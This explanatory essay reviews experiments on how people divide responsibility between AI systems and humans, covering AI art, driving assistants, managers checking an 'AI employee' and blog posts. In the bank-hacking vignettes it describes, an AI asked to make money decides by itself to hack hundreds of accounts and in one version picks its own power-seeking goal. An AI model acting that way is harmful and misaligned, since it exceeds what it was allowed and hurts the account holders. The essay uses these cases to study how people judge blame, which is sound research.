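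Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based their experiments on this case. In one, about 320 people read about how a picture was made, with the AI described either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and brought a fine. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work it learned from. They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

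People who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. They also moved money from the artist to the technologist. The description therefore shifted some responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it, as well as to the machine. If this holds for companies, a developer that calls its product an agent may attract more blame for what the product does.

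Participants held the artist most accountable, followed by the curator, the technologist and finally the crowd, whichever description they read. On the library view, the crowd are the closest thing a model has to authors, but these participants evidently did not see them that way.

In one of the two descriptions, a person uses the AI to make a picture, while in the other the AI sounds as if it makes the picture itself. Participants may have responded to what the AI seemed to do as much as to what the story called it. In another of the experiments, participants who thought of the AI as more human-like held it more responsible, although everyone had read the same account of how the picture was made.

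### A tool that shares responsibility

People can call something a tool and still hold it responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some stories and inactive in others, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

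When the driver crashed, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, the gap between active and inactive assistants was 137 points, and participants rated the active assistant about as responsible as the driver. Yet in every version, they strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a human-like voice can't explain the result.

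Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash stories with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. This time, the main analysis found no significant difference between an active and an inactive device. This suggests that mentioning AI matters, but the evidence is weaker than a single experiment comparing the two devices would have provided, because the follow-up was much smaller and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the AI or the ordinary device.

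A shop that calls its chatbot a tool therefore can't assume that customers will hold only the shop responsible. The results also don't support a simple rule that people assign responsibility only to agents. Perhaps participants meant only that the assistant had made a difference to the outcome, as good brakes can, but they did not treat the ordinary warning device the same way.

### Managers and an AI employee called ALEX-3

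Some companies now give AI systems names and job titles. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that when something goes wrong in one manager's organisation, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

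About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same managers to take part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that the documents were drafted with an AI tool, some that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some that they came from Alex, a human employee. All three groups received the same documents. Of the 857 managers who completed the experiment, 813 passed the attention check.

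On average, the description made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But it did among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. The table compares them with the other managers. Each figure for the AI employee is the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect.

| Outcome | AI on chart: tool | AI on chart: AI employee | Not on chart: tool | Not on chart: AI employee |
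|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Errors caught (%) | 37 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| Asked for further review (%) | 50 | 72 | 45 | 42 |
| Accountability given to self (%) | 51 | 42 | 62 | 62 |
| Accountability given to the AI (%) | 19 | 27 | 12 | 14 |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that marked real errors. It fell by about 16 per cent among managers with AI on the chart, and requests for further review rose by 44 per cent. These managers still assigned more accountability to themselves than to the AI, but the gap narrowed from 32 points to 15. Other organisations showed little evidence of any of these effects.

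Accuracy did not fall when managers believed a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" can't explain the result by itself. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat an AI employee as a separate category, and so neither check its work as if it were their own nor supervise it as they would a person's.

Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers who ask for another review are "just kind of kicking it down the road". The results also allow a kinder interpretation, that asking for help was often the right decision. Managers could earn a reward for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but faced a penalty if they had caught most of them. Those in the affected group caught less than a third on average. Their requests also matched their performance better than did the requests of managers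 who thought they were checking a tool's work. The company would still have to pay a second person to find what the first had missed.

If 23 per cent of the 813 managers had AI on the chart, the affected group was only about 190 people, or some 60 for each description. The difference between the two kinds of organisation was statistically clear for requests for review, weaker for accuracy, and only marginal for accountability. Organisations with AI on the chart also tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, and found no sign that they did. But managers were not randomly assigned to employers, so some other difference could be responsible.

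The descriptions also differed in ways that might have affected the results by themselves. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. A manager might reasonably check a system's work less carefully after supervising it for six months, whatever it is called.

These detailed figures come from a draft dated March 2026. According to HCAMag, the version published in July still reports a 16 per cent drop, and only among managers with AI on the chart. Other accounts left out that condition. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reported that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by three of the researchers and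 a colleague, gives the same figure for managers in general. The experiment found no drop on average, but readers of either account might conclude that giving software a job title makes any manager careless.

### Who chose to hack the bank

ALEX-3 did the same work under every description, but other experiments change what the AI does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote a story in which Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much each had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the AI an average of 80 and Brown 42.

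The researchers then varied who chose the goal (getting money) and who chose the means (hacking), with about 160 new participants. Another 160 read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average ratings for causation and blame.

| Story | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
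| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money; Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Who chose the illegal means made a large difference. Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose to hack. They did not rate the AI any higher as a cause when it also chose the goal, even though in that story it was seeking power and Brown had only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign.

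Participants also judged a human more harshly than an AI for doing the same thing. They gave Brown a blame rating of 94 for choosing to hack the bank, compared with 74 for the AI. When Brown or the AI ordered the other to do it, participants blamed Brown more, whether he gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free to disobey. That is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how much freedom or control participants thought each had.

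These ratings don't show the effect of calling a system an agent, because the AIs being judged did different things. We would expect people to judge an AI that carries out an order differently from one that thinks of a crime, even if the story used the same word for both. The results are more relevant to how much an operator lets a system decide. A shop that gives its chatbot a fixed refund policy is closer to the first row, and one that tells it to keep customers happy by any means is closer to the second.

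### When another party enters the story

The next experiment, again with 160 people, added the AI's developer. In one story, the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it to get ahead of competitors. Brown then ordered the hacking. Participants gave Brown a causal rating of 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54. The difference between Brown and the developer was not statistically significant. Participants thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm.

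In the other story, the developer had not tested the system properly, Brown asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. Participants now saw the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI. Brown's rating was 38, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment without the developer, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. Brown's lower rating is surprising because the new story also made him look worse, since he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised although the developer expected users to watch it.

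Carro and Lagnado also split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the attack and an agentic part that carried it out. In the story where Brown asked only for money, participants gave the agentic part a causal rating of 78, the language model 69 and Brown 25. When Brown ordered the hacking himself, splitting the AI made little difference, and participants still rated him the main cause.

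This comes closer than the other bank stories to changing only the description. Brown makes the same request and the AI does much the same thing, but his causal rating is half what it was when the story treated the AI as one system. Participants rated each party separately, so they could give points to the extra part without taking any from Brown. A company might therefore seem less responsible for a failure if it described its system as a long list of components, though the experiment did not test this. The two sets of ratings also came from separate groups of participants, and those who read about the split system were about eight years older on average.

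### Credit for a blog post

The bank stories concern only harm, but people may judge the user differently when an output does good. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people: 448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin has written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

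Robin received less credit for a helpful post from a standard model than for one written by hand. The difference was 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the comparison with handwritten posts in Singapore. The personalised model raised Robin's credit by 14 points in the United Kingdom and 18 in both the United States and Singapore, compared with the standard model. In China the difference was only 5 points and not statistically significant. In the three countries with usable data on handwritten posts, Robin received about as much credit with the personalised model as without AI.

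Blame, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the standard and personalised models in three countries. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers took account of participants' experience and attitudes. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the post by hand.

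Earp and colleagues had expected this difference between credit and blame. Using a model takes less effort and skill, which is a reason to give the user less credit. But publishing something after a quick skim is careless no matter who or what wrote it.

The results for credit suggest that people care where a model's material comes from. Many participants counted Robin's earlier writing, which went into the personalised model, as a contribution to the new post. In the art study, the crowd whose work trained the algorithm had also contributed, but participants ranked the crowd last for credit. People may give more credit for training material when its author also asked for the output, or when one author's contribution is easy to identify, but neither study tested these explanations.

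The researchers collected the answers between July and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. People who now use language models every day might judge Robin differently. About a fifth of the original British, American and Singaporean participants failed the comprehension check, so the results exclude many people who found the explanation of language models hard to follow.

### Tools, teammates and collaborators

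People sometimes use more than one metaphor for AI. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 76 per cent of managers whose organisation chart included AI said their organisation presents AI as a tool, and 51 per cent said it presents AI as a teammate. At least a quarter must therefore have heard both. Managers whose leaders spoke of AI teammates tended to be more enthusiastic about using AI, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how the organisation would use it. These are only correlations. In the experiment, describing the drafts as the work of an AI employee had no clear effect on enthusiasm or job worries.

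*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people perceive art made with AI, adds the metaphor of a collaborator. It describes a partnership in which the system contributes unpredictable variation, while the human provides the vision and chooses among the results. The human still directs most of the work and is mostly accountable for it. So people can call a system a collaborator without giving it an equal share of the responsibility.

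*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), argues that even ordinary grammar can suggest a mind. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. The review calls seeing a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. It also cites a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move around a screen and described a story of pursuit and conflict.

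People see intentions even in moving triangles, so a company probably can't stop them from seeing intentions in a chatbot just by calling it software. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, within objectives and limits set by people. The term is accurate for many systems, but participants in the driving study combined the two ideas without any such term. The review lists 21 concerns about human-like descriptions but doesn't aim to be exhaustive or systematic, so it is a better guide to what researchers worry about than to how often these problems occur.

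### Conflicting results and invented cases

Studies disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and a study about agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. A healthcare study found that people blamed machines and humans similarly. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that simply pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible, which looks like the opposite of what happened with ALEX-3.

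Some of these results may be compatible. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts were judging their own accountability, and people may be more willing to share responsibility with a machine when they would otherwise bear it alone. Someone judging another person's work has no such motive. The stories also differ in who made the decision, what the human could have prevented and whether anyone broke a rule, so there may be no general answer to whether people blame the AI or the human more.

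In most of the studies, people judge fictional events. Brown's readers have no stake in Zonda National Bank, which an AI robs in the story, and they learn from the story exactly what everyone did. After a real incident, people have to work out what happened from incomplete logs and the accounts of companies that want to protect themselves. The experiment with managers is more realistic because the managers had to find errors and could gain or lose money. But they would not keep working with ALEX-3 afterward, and they had no boss who would see their mistakes.

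The samples also limit how far the results apply. Participants in the bank experiments came only from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the results from China suggest that country can matter. Between 50 and 80 people read each bank story, which is enough to detect the biggest differences in the table but not to rule out small ones. For example, people may judge an AI slightly differently when it chooses the goal as well as the means.

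### From blaming to deserving blame

Carro and Lagnado say their findings run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible for what a highly autonomous AI did. But Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame people for harms they couldn't predict. He didn't claim that people would stop blaming them, so a survey can't show that he was wrong. If participants blame a developer who took every reasonable precaution, they may be treating the developer unfairly.

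People often blame the wrong person. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who shouts at an airline employee about a cancelled flight, though the employee didn't cause the cancellation. The employee still wouldn't be responsible if many other travellers did the same.

The experiments also give reasons to distrust some of the ratings. When Brown asked only for money, his average blame rating was 50 if the story described the AI as one system and 28 if it described the AI as two parts. He did the same thing in both versions, so the two ratings can't both be right about how much blame he deserves. To decide between them, we would have to ask what Brown knew, what he should have expected and whether he could have stopped the AI, and more ratings from the public would not answer those questions.

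The ratings still matter because jurors, customers and managers bring similar intuitions to real cases, and legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense. Organisations can also decide who is responsible before an error occurs. Wiles recommends in HCAMag that every AI agent have a named owner who answers for its mistakes. The owner would then know before opening ALEX-3's drafts that they would have to explain any error left in them. This would be fair only if the owner also had enough time to check the work and the authority to stop the agent.
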